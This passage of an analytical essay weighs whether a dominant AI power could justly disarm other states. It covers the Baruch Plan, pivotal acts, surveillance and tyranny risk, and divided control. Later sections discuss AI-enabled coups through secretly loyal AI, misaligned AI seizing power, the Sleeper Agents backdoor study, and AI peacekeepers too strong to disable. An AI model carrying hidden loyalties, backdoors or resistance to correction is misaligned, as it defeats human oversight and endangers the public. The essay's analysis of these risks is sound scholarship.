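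The current law requires much less. Under Article 51, as Buchanan and Keohane point out, a state that uses force in self-defence reports on its own conduct, and an unfavourable report has no stated consequences. They also foresee that a strong state might promise compensation and then refuse to pay, so they propose that it deposit assets with a third party beforehand, as Iran and the United States did when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. To stop the attacker from vetoing the commission's findings, the Council could agree in advance to treat votes on them as procedural, since the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes.

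A deposit could make an attacker need stronger evidence before an attack is worthwhile. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the attacker gains 30 if the weapon exists and loses 10 if it doesn't. It then gains on average if the weapon is more than 25 per cent likely to exist. If it also loses a deposit of 50 if the weapon doesn't exist, that threshold rises to 67 per cent. But if AI makes the attacker's economy so much larger that losing the deposit hurts only a tenth as much, the threshold falls to 33 per cent. If the attacker can take the deposit back, the threshold returns to 25 per cent.

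Patell and Guest found this same problem with promises of restraint, and a dominant power makes it severe. Penalties would still work on the smaller states that voted against an attack, so they might learn to vote yes. The commission would also have trouble deciding who was right. It could see that Iraq had no arsenal in 2003, but a successful raid on a laboratory destroys much of the evidence, and nobody can observe what the target would have done with the weapon. Publishing the case beforehand would still let other governments look for errors before anyone died, even if nobody could punish the attacker.

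### The Baruch Plan

Weak states often complain that strong ones forbid others what they keep for themselves. In Resolution 487, the Security Council noted that Israel, unlike Iraq, had not joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and asked Israel to put its nuclear plants under safeguards. Israel has not done so at its main reactor. McMahan makes a similar point about the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the Bush administration justified by citing Iraq's weapons, recent aggression and threatening language. Critics replied that, with some adjustment, all of these were true of the United States. The administration could say that only unjust threats count, but people in most countries believe their own threats are just.

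The strongest state can answer the complaint by accepting the same rule as everyone else, and in 1946 the United States offered to do this with the atomic bomb. It was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine. A group led by Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, had proposed an international authority to own or manage every dangerous facility, from uranium mines to plutonium plants. Countries would keep only the safer activities, such as research with small amounts of material. Inspectors wouldn't need to guess what a national enrichment plant was for, because having one would break the rules.

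The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its veto to escape it. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and give the authority its knowledge of how to make them.

The order of these steps was a large part of the Soviet objection. The authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium, which meant letting foreigners into the Soviet Union, while the United States kept its bombs until later stages. If the process had broken down halfway, the Americans would have had their bombs and a map of Soviet mines and factories. On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban the weapons and destroy all stocks within three months. Each state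 would punish violations under its own laws. If that process had broken down, the United States would have lost its bombs and had no reliable way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building any.

The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. The United States had far more friends in the UN, so Soviet leaders expected that an authority run by majority vote would follow American wishes while controlling part of the Soviet economy. Baruch thought a treaty was worthless if violators could use a veto to protect themselves. But punishing a great power would probably mean a world war, whatever the voting rules were. Buchanan and Keohane quote the political scientist I. L. Claude, who compared the veto to an electrical fuse because it safely disables the Security Council when the great powers are in sharp conflict. Acheson disliked the punishment clauses because he thought they added nothing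 and would lose Soviet agreement.

In December the commission approved the American plan ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could go no further without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. A fairer order of steps might not have saved the plan, since Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and distrusted all inspectors. The United States had tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks.

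The plan was more generous than anything most dominant powers have offered, yet the weaker rival still had good reasons to refuse it. A dominant AI power would face the same problem with the order of steps. It could ask small states to open their laboratories while it kept its own most powerful AI until the system worked. Those states would give up their only protection in return for a promise. The United States also had a reason to bargain in 1946 because it knew its monopoly would end, whereas a power that expected its lead to grow might not have that reason.

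### Russell's threat

The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the United States should have pressed harder. In the late 1940s he argued that the bomb would eventually destroy civilization unless a single world authority was strong enough to control it, and that the time to create one was while only America had the bomb. In a talk in December 1947 he suggested that a powerful alliance could invite the Soviet Union to join on the alliance's terms and threaten war if the Soviets refused. He expected them to give in. In a private letter of 1948 he accepted that in such a war Soviet troops might overrun western Europe and do permanent damage there, but he still thought the war would be worth fighting.

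Russell later denied supporting this, but he admitted it in a BBC interview in 1959. He said he had wanted to put great pressure on the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch proposal, and had thought war might be necessary if it kept refusing. He explained that a government couldn't make the threat unless it was prepared to have its bluff called. By 1959 the Soviet Union had many nuclear weapons, and Russell was leading a campaign for Britain to give up its own.

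His argument is harder to dismiss than it sounds. Suppose the threat had an even chance of causing a war that killed 30 million people, or 15 million expected deaths. If an uncontrolled arms race had more than a 3 per cent chance of ending in a war that killed 500 million, threatening would have led to fewer deaths on average. No such war has happened in the eighty years since, but this doesn't show that the chance was below 3 per cent.

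The sum leaves out whether the new authority would have lasted. After a war it would have had to govern a ruined Soviet Union, and even without one it would have had to inspect a country that had submitted only out of fear. Most of the 30 million would also have had no say in Stalin's decision, like McMahan's conscripts. And Russell gave the decision to whoever had a monopoly on the bomb. If the Soviet Union had built it first, the same reasoning would have allowed Stalin to demand that everyone join an authority on his terms.

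### Disarmament by consent

If a state freely agrees to disarm in return for compensation and a guarantee of its sovereignty, it has much less to complain about. Matolcsi hoped that most countries would accept such a deal. Ukraine made one in 1994. It had inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union, though Moscow still controlled the codes needed to use them. Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia in return for fuel for its power stations, financial help, and a promise from Russia, Britain and the United States to respect its borders. The last warhead left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

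Ukraine might have struggled to keep the nuclear weapons anyway, because it would have had to replace the Russian controls and maintain the warheads under heavy foreign pressure. But it gave them up as promised, and Russia, one of its guarantors, attacked it. The other guarantors sent weapons and money after 2022, which helped Ukraine survive as a state. A country disarmed by a dominant AI power might have no other guarantor strong enough to help.

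Compensation is more dependable than a guarantee if it arrives before the state disarms, or gives the state something it can keep. A vaccine factory or power station on the state's own territory is harder to withdraw than a yearly payment. Control over part of the inspection system might be worth even more, particularly if the inspectors also visited the dominant power's laboratories. The compensation would also have to be fair to states that had never built a weapon, or they would learn to start weapons programmes in order to be compensated for ending them.

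In *Coercive Cooperation*, K. Eric Drexler proposes using pressure to push a reluctant rival state towards an arrangement that benefits both sides. He thinks advanced AI could design and build enough defensive weapons and verification systems to make every great power secure. States don't pursue this because they think it is impossible, because their armed forces plan for winning, and because they fear that the other side would exploit any restraint.

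Drexler's example gives each side a payoff of 95 if both cooperate. If only one seeks domination, it gains 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek it, each gambles on gaining or losing 100. He says that rational states with enough confidence in each other would cooperate. But on these numbers, each does slightly better by cheating on a partner that cooperates. Assuming even odds in the gamble, cooperation becomes the better choice if the other side has more than a 5 per cent chance of discovering the cheating in time to compete. Even fairly weak verification could then be enough to sustain cooperation, because Drexler assumes that domination is worth little more than a good peace.

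Drexler prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from Schelling. To threaten is to promise to punish someone even though doing so would also hurt oneself, while to warn is to say what one would do anyway because of the situation. Drexler would mostly warn a rival that an arms race risks destroying both countries. He would also publish detailed technical and strategic analysis so that the rival's officials could check it and argue for the deal themselves. The rival would be welcome to apply the same pressure in return.

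This suits two powers that both fear losing. If one side were 95 per cent likely to win the gamble, it would expect to gain 90 from fighting, so it would still prefer a deal worth 95. The weaker side would expect to lose 90, so almost any terms would be better for it. Compared with fighting, both could gain from a deal in which the weaker side gave up nearly everything. Whether an agreement counts as consent therefore depends on what would have happened without it, which a dominant power can make as bad as it likes.

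Drexler also says that if a rival understands that mutual security is feasible and still refuses it, this may reveal hostile intentions. That inference is risky when the rival is a weak state, as the United States found after it misread Saddam's obstruction. A state should be able to refuse a particular inspector or ask for different terms without that counting as evidence against it.

### Imposing a scheme on everyone

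Bostrom notes that a dominant enough superpower could stabilise a vulnerable world by imposing a scheme on its own. But his requirement for stability is only that somebody can reliably prevent the devastation of civilization, so a cruel superpower could meet it as well as a kind one. A regime that stopped every engineered virus but took half of every other country's income would qualify.

A scheme is legitimate only if the people under it have some reason besides fear to accept it. Preventing a plague is such a reason, and may be a strong one. But it supports only the measures needed to prevent the plague, and it doesn't show why this particular superpower should choose them. If several governments could do the job, or share it, the strongest one needs a further argument for doing it alone.

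In a real emergency there might be no time to get anyone's consent. McMahan's example of the dangerous boy suggests that the superpower might then be justified in overriding other countries' rights, but would still wrong the people who had done nothing. It would owe them compensation for the damage, and it should hand over control or ask for their agreement once the danger had passed. The disarmed countries would have no way to enforce either obligation.

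## Does removing the threateners create a greater danger at the centre?

A dominant power that can find a secret laboratory anywhere in the world can also find a dissident, an illegal printing press or a group of officers planning a revolt. Stopping attacks and crushing opposition require mostly the same cameras, software and drones. Disarming other countries adds to the danger, because those countries might otherwise shelter a tyrant's opponents or fight him.

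According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a regime that wanted to last indefinitely would first have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate external competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. No totalitarian state has come close to doing this. But a power that had disarmed everyone else would have no external competition left, and its surveillance would help it suppress internal resistance. This could happen without anyone planning it from the start. An elected leader might refuse to leave office, the officials who ran the system might take it over, or a later and worse government might inherit it. Each of these would be a capture of the system, meaning that a person or group uses it to hold power permanently.

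Citizens of the dominant power would be in danger too. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a superintelligence able to overpower foreign armies would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks to survive. A race makes this worse because the state has to build the system quickly and in secret, without public debate.

In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) argue that a more unified world, with global institutions able to settle disputes, would face a lower risk of human extinction. Great powers would fight less, cooperate better against pandemics, and have less reason to build weapons programmes like the Soviet biological one, which could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox. Jebari and Adler cite Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century,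 which would add up to 84 per cent over a thousand years if the risk per century stayed constant.

However, they consider only extinction, so a cruel regime that kept humanity alive would count as a success. They also define their world system as one whose members see its authority as legitimate. A dominant power that had disarmed its rivals by force would not start with that legitimacy.

### Why totalitarian states have ended

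The economist Bryan Caplan examines how long a totalitarian world order might last in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In extracts published by the economics site Econlib (2005), he observes that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years before losing the war. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. Caplan asks whether totalitarianism is bound to be brief or the world was lucky.

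Caplan thinks the survival of a totalitarian regime depends mainly on succession. The regime outlasts its founder only if the next leaders believe in it as firmly as he did. But a regime with freer and richer rivals has to learn from them to avoid falling dangerously behind, so its future leaders find out how other people live, which can destroy their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant. Caplan therefore considers any movement towards world government the main political danger, and any technology that solves the succession problem the main technical one.

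Advanced AI might be such a technology. A ruler could train AI systems to carry out his wishes and arrange for them to run the police after his death. Unlike a human heir, they wouldn't grow old, and their goals might never change.

North Korea both supports and complicates his theory. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice while keeping most of the population cut off from the world, and the country has become far poorer than South Korea. That poverty would be less dangerous to the regime without a richer neighbour. But Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland and still came home to run the dictatorship, so seeing how others live doesn't always change a successor's mind.

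One of Caplan's readers made a different objection on Econlib. Dictators often justify emergency powers by pointing to a foreign enemy, they argued, and a world government would have none. That would be reassuring about world government in general, but less so about one meant to stop hidden threateners, because it could always claim that somebody was making a virus and the public would have no way to check.

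Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand years, though he said in extracts on Econlib (2008) that this involved a lot of guesswork. Spread evenly over the next thousand years, that is about 0.5 per cent a century. But the figure averages over all the futures he thought possible, and the chance would presumably be higher if one power had already disarmed the rest.

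Caplan also argues that people underrate doing nothing. Few of the problems that totalitarian movements promised to solve were as intolerable as they seemed, and many countries that "did nothing" about poverty grew rich. He fears that exaggerated predictions of doom could become the excuse for world government. The comparison with poverty works only if people can live with the danger while they wait. His argument won't persuade someone who believes that a few thousand people will soon be able to start a deadly pandemic, but it is a good reason to ask for strong evidence of that threat.

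The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people can escape a bad government by moving abroad, but can't escape a world government. This objection is weaker against a regime that controls only weapons and advanced AI and leaves everything else to individual countries. Matolcsi hopes for such a regime and would guarantee everyone the right to leave their country, with new cities for refugees, in Antarctica if necessary. This would let refugees escape their own dictator, but they would still be subject to the peacekeepers.

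### A ruler who needs fewer people

Rulers have always depended on others to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow and detained President Gorbachev, but units that were supposed to storm the Russian parliament refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Secrecy also becomes harder as more people take part. If a plot needs 100 officers and each is 5 per cent likely to report it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.6 per cent. If automated weapons reduce the number of officers needed to five, that chance rises to about 77 per cent.

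In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought published *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. They identify three main sources of risk:

1. **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state or company could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal.
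2. **Secret loyalty.** Somebody who helps to develop an AI system could train it to serve him while it appears to serve the institution that uses it. If the armed forces then adopted the system widely, he could seize control of them.
3. **Exclusive access.** A few people could use much better AI than anyone else has to design weapons, hack computers and plan the coup.

A system for disarming or watching the world would increase all three risks. It would need automated forces that act quickly, which makes it tempting to give one leader command of them. The same few AI models would run in many countries, so one hidden loyalty could affect all of those countries. The system is also meant to keep the most dangerous capabilities from everyone except those who control it.

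AI enforcers could also be a better safeguard than soldiers. A plotter who relies on soldiers needs to find only enough willing officers. Copies of one AI model, however, tend to behave alike, so if developers succeeded in training the model to refuse unconstitutional orders, every drone running it would refuse. They might also all obey if the training failed. The outcome would depend on how one model was trained instead of on many separate human decisions, and the people with the most to gain from a coup may control that training.

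A human coup might also help an AI system take over for itself. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that someone who used AI to seize power would probably make it very easy for misaligned AI, which has its own aims that conflict with people's, to seize power instead. The plotter has to remove the people who could stop him, including those who could stop the AI.

### Bostrom's replies

Bostrom called an idle surveillance system "turnkey totalitarianism" because somebody need only switch it on. He also quoted the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the police switched on only with a warrant. Even if the police scrupulously obeyed the law for years, the cameras would be hard to remove, and a later government that didn't obey it could use them. Bostrom also feared that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that could show people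 a better way to live.

He gave two reasons why building the system might be right anyway. One is that a careful project begun in calm times may prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful system has a 10 per cent chance of capture over a century and a rushed one has a 30 per cent chance. If there is a 40 per cent chance that a crisis would otherwise lead to the rushed system, waiting carries a 12 per cent risk of capture, so building the careful system now is slightly safer. Waiting is safer if the chance of a crisis leading to the rushed system is below a third.

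This reasoning depends on the careful system staying careful. A frightened government might remove the system's safeguards and use the cameras already in place. If that happened in every crisis and raised the risk to 30 per cent, the total risk would be 18 per cent for building early (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30) and 12 per cent for waiting. Bostrom's first reply therefore holds only if the safeguards would survive the kind of panic he expects.

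He also replies that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for protection from catastrophe. This assumes that the catastrophe is likely enough, that the system would prevent it, and that a lasting tyranny wouldn't be too much worse.

### How much risk of capture is acceptable?

Suppose that the world faces a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and that prevention reduces this to 0.1 per cent. Prevention also creates an additional yearly chance, *q*, that somebody captures the system and establishes a lasting tyranny. If that tyranny counts as twice as bad as the catastrophe, prevention does more good than harm as long as

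2*q* < 0.5% − 0.1%

The gain vanishes when *q* reaches 0.2 per cent a year. That sounds tiny, but it adds up to about 18 per cent over a century. These numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on how bad the tyranny would be:

| Badness of the tyranny, if the catastrophe counts as 1 | Break-even chance of capture per year | Over a century |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 55% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 33% |
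| 2 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 4% |
| 50 | 0.008% | 0.8% |

The right weight for tyranny depends partly on the catastrophe it is compared with. Some people would rather live under a dictatorship than have humanity die out, so they would give tyranny a weight below 1 if the alternative were extinction. But Bostrom's threshold for devastation is much lower, at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, and civilization might recover from that.

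The answer also depends on how long the tyranny would last. Suppose a catastrophe does as much harm as losing ten good years for all of humanity, and tyranny makes every year half as good. A 40-year tyranny is then equivalent to losing 20 good years, twice the harm of the catastrophe, so it has a weight of 2. A thousand-year tyranny would have a weight of 50. Caplan's argument is therefore more serious than it first appears, because removing outside rivals makes a tyranny both more likely and longer-lasting. With a weight of 50, an extra risk of tyranny of 0.8 per cent over a century would cancel the whole benefit of prevention, and nobody can estimate the chance of a future dictatorship that precisely.

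Doubts about the original danger matter just as much. If the yearly risk without prevention were 0.2 per cent instead of 0.5, prevention would remove only 0.1 percentage points, and the break-even chance of capture at a weight of 2 would fall to 0.05 per cent. A government that exaggerated threats would therefore also exaggerate how much risk of tyranny its citizens should accept.

A narrower system can be better overall even if it prevents less. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.5 per cent, and capture counts as twice as bad as catastrophe. If watching everyone cuts the risk to 0.1 per cent but adds a 0.15 per cent chance of capture, the net gain is 0.1 percentage points. If tracking a few critical inputs cuts the risk only to 0.3 per cent but adds a 0.02 per cent chance of capture, the net gain is 0.16 points.

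### A pivotal act

Some people who work on AI safety have considered a "pivotal act", one decisive action that prevents others from building dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for one in "AGI Ruin", a June 2022 essay. He thought the leading developer couldn't make the world safe just by holding back, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He expected that two years after the leader became able to destroy the world with AI, five others would be able to as well. He concluded that while only one or a few developers had such powerful AI, they would have to use it to stop the rest.

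Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He offered this as a rough indication of how much power such an act would take, and said he wouldn't want anyone to do it. He also thought that no weak, obviously safe AI could carry out a pivotal act, so the developer would have to trust a system powerful enough to be catastrophic.

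Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had objected to such plans in an essay two months earlier. He argued that they do harm long before anyone acts on them. A laboratory that hopes to shut down its rivals by force gives them reasons to distrust it and to race, and makes cooperation on safety harder. Its own staff and the public may distrust it too. Critch preferred that developers demonstrate the danger, so that governments and other institutions could impose limits openly.

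His objection resembles the warning in *The Manhattan Trap* that states may attack a project they expect to destroy their ability to retaliate. A plan for a pivotal act can also create the conditions that seem to justify it. Suppose that open cooperation has a 50 per cent chance of preventing disaster and a pivotal act has a 40 per cent chance, so cooperation is the better choice. If rivals learn of the plan and their distrust reduces cooperation's chance of success to 30 per cent, the pivotal act becomes the better choice.

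The disagreement depends mostly on how much time there is and what governments would do with it. Yudkowsky's argument is strong if a second developer will soon destroy the world whatever anyone says to it. But people would still know how to make chips after the old ones were burned, so whoever burned them would also have to watch for new factories and stop those. An act that took a few hours would therefore lead to permanent enforcement by a group that nobody had chosen.

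### Could AI systems keep the peace?

AI systems would probably do that enforcement, since no human force could watch every laboratory and data centre. In *Pause at least after unipolarity*, Matolcsi argues that this needs less trust than building superintelligence does, because the peacekeepers would only have to maintain the peace and prevent anyone from building smarter AI or terrible weapons. He says there are people he would trust to do this if they could be copied a billion times. He thinks many AI systems as thoughtful and benevolent as the average researcher at an AI company might also do it well, with clever checks and balances. He would be much more afraid of asking the same systems to design a superintelligence whose values would shape the whole future.

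A commenter replied that the distinction may come too late, because once people have handed so much power to AI, they no longer decide whether AI development continues. In the commenter's view, either the systems are trustworthy enough to manage the next step wisely, which includes refusing to take it, or humanity has already lost control. Matolcsi answered that guiding a superintelligence takes far more wisdom than peacekeeping. He also thought that AI that would slowly drift away from a peacekeeping mission could hardly be trusted to manage an intelligence explosion.

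Another commenter thought that studying the AI systems for five years could make people highly confident that the systems weren't scheming, and that a longer pause might not solve the remaining problems. Matolcsi accepted that scientists might establish this much in five to ten years, but he doubted that ordinary people could understand and consent to a handover of power in only about two election cycles.

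His comparison is partly convincing, because peacekeepers don't have to understand a mind far beyond their own. But a narrow task can require broad powers and difficult judgements. The peacekeepers would have to decide whether a vaccine laboratory was a weapons laboratory, and whether a border clash was an invasion. Matolcsi thinks the arrangement would be stable only if they were too strong for any major power to disable if it tried to leave. People then couldn't use force to correct a serious mistake. He suggests that the AI could stop enforcing the rules if all the major powers agreed, but a power that benefited from the mistake could refuse.

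Such systems are hard to test beforehand. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023, and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The experiment is good evidence about secret loyalties, which somebody would also instil deliberately, but it doesn't show that models develop such behaviour naturally.

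An experiment that Anthropic published in 2025 was more encouraging. Researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, and it had no access to the model's internal workings or training data. Outside inspectors would therefore need deep access to the peacekeepers, which the dominant power might refuse, arguing that it would help threateners find weaknesses. A real plotter would also hide a loyalty more carefully than researchers who wanted a fair test.

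### Divided control

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist whose work Jebari and Adler discuss, doubts that a world state with all the weapons is the best protection against those weapons. He would have states place them under controls that require several separate authorities to agree, so that no centre could use them alone. Applied to a dominant AI power, this might mean that one body runs the sensors, another commands the drones, and a third can veto an operation. Each body could get its AI from a different developer, so that a secret loyalty in one AI wouldn't compromise all three bodies.

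If each body had a 5 per cent chance per decade of falling under the control of the same faction, and these chances were independent, the faction would control all three with a probability of about 0.01 per cent. The assumption of independence is the weak part of this calculation. If there were also a 1 per cent chance per decade that an emergency law put all three bodies under one leader, that would be about eighty times as likely as three independent takeovers. Whoever appoints the supervisors could also bring all three bodies under one leader, but less visibly. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter described a cynical scenario in which leaders use the fear of a coup to justify installing their own allies at AI companies.

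Vetoes also block some justified operations. If each of the three bodies independently approves 95 per cent of the necessary operations, all three approve about 86 per cent. In the break-even example, the yearly risk of catastrophe would then be about 0.16 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. At a weight of 2, the acceptable chance of capture falls from 0.2 per cent to about 0.17 per cent. Divided control is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the yearly chance of capture by more than 0.03 percentage points. It looks much less attractive against a threat that leaves only minutes to respond.

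### Expiry dates

A government could also set a date on which the powers end unless legislators renew them. This limits how long both the risk and the protection last. If the yearly risk and protection stay constant, an expiry date doesn't affect whether prevention is worthwhile. It is useful if the risk of capture grows as officials become more entrenched. Suppose that in the break-even example this risk starts at 0.1 per cent a year and rises by 0.01 percentage points annually. Prevention does more good than harm in each of the first ten years and more harm than good afterwards, and by the twentieth year the later losses have cancelled the earlier gains.

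Whether enforcement continues or ends by default matters a great deal. If five major powers must all agree to end it, and each is 80 per cent likely to agree, it ends with a probability of only 33 per cent. If all five must instead agree to renew it, it continues with the same probability. Matolcsi uses the second kind of default for a different purpose, to keep a pause in AI development from lasting forever. He suggests allowing the next increase in AI capabilities after 100 years and sending out the first ship to colonise space after 200, unless 80 per cent of the population votes against it.

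Expiry dates have a mixed record. The NSA collected telephone records in bulk under a provision that the US Congress had earlier set to expire in 2005 and then extended repeatedly. The provision lapsed in June 2015, two years after Snowden's revelations, and Congress restored it the next day in a form that ended the bulk collection. The deadline forced a decision, but legislators used it to impose limits only after the public had learned what the government was doing.

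Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire in April 1937. By then the Nazis had banned every other party. The Reichstag renewed the act twice, and in 1943 Hitler extended it by decree.
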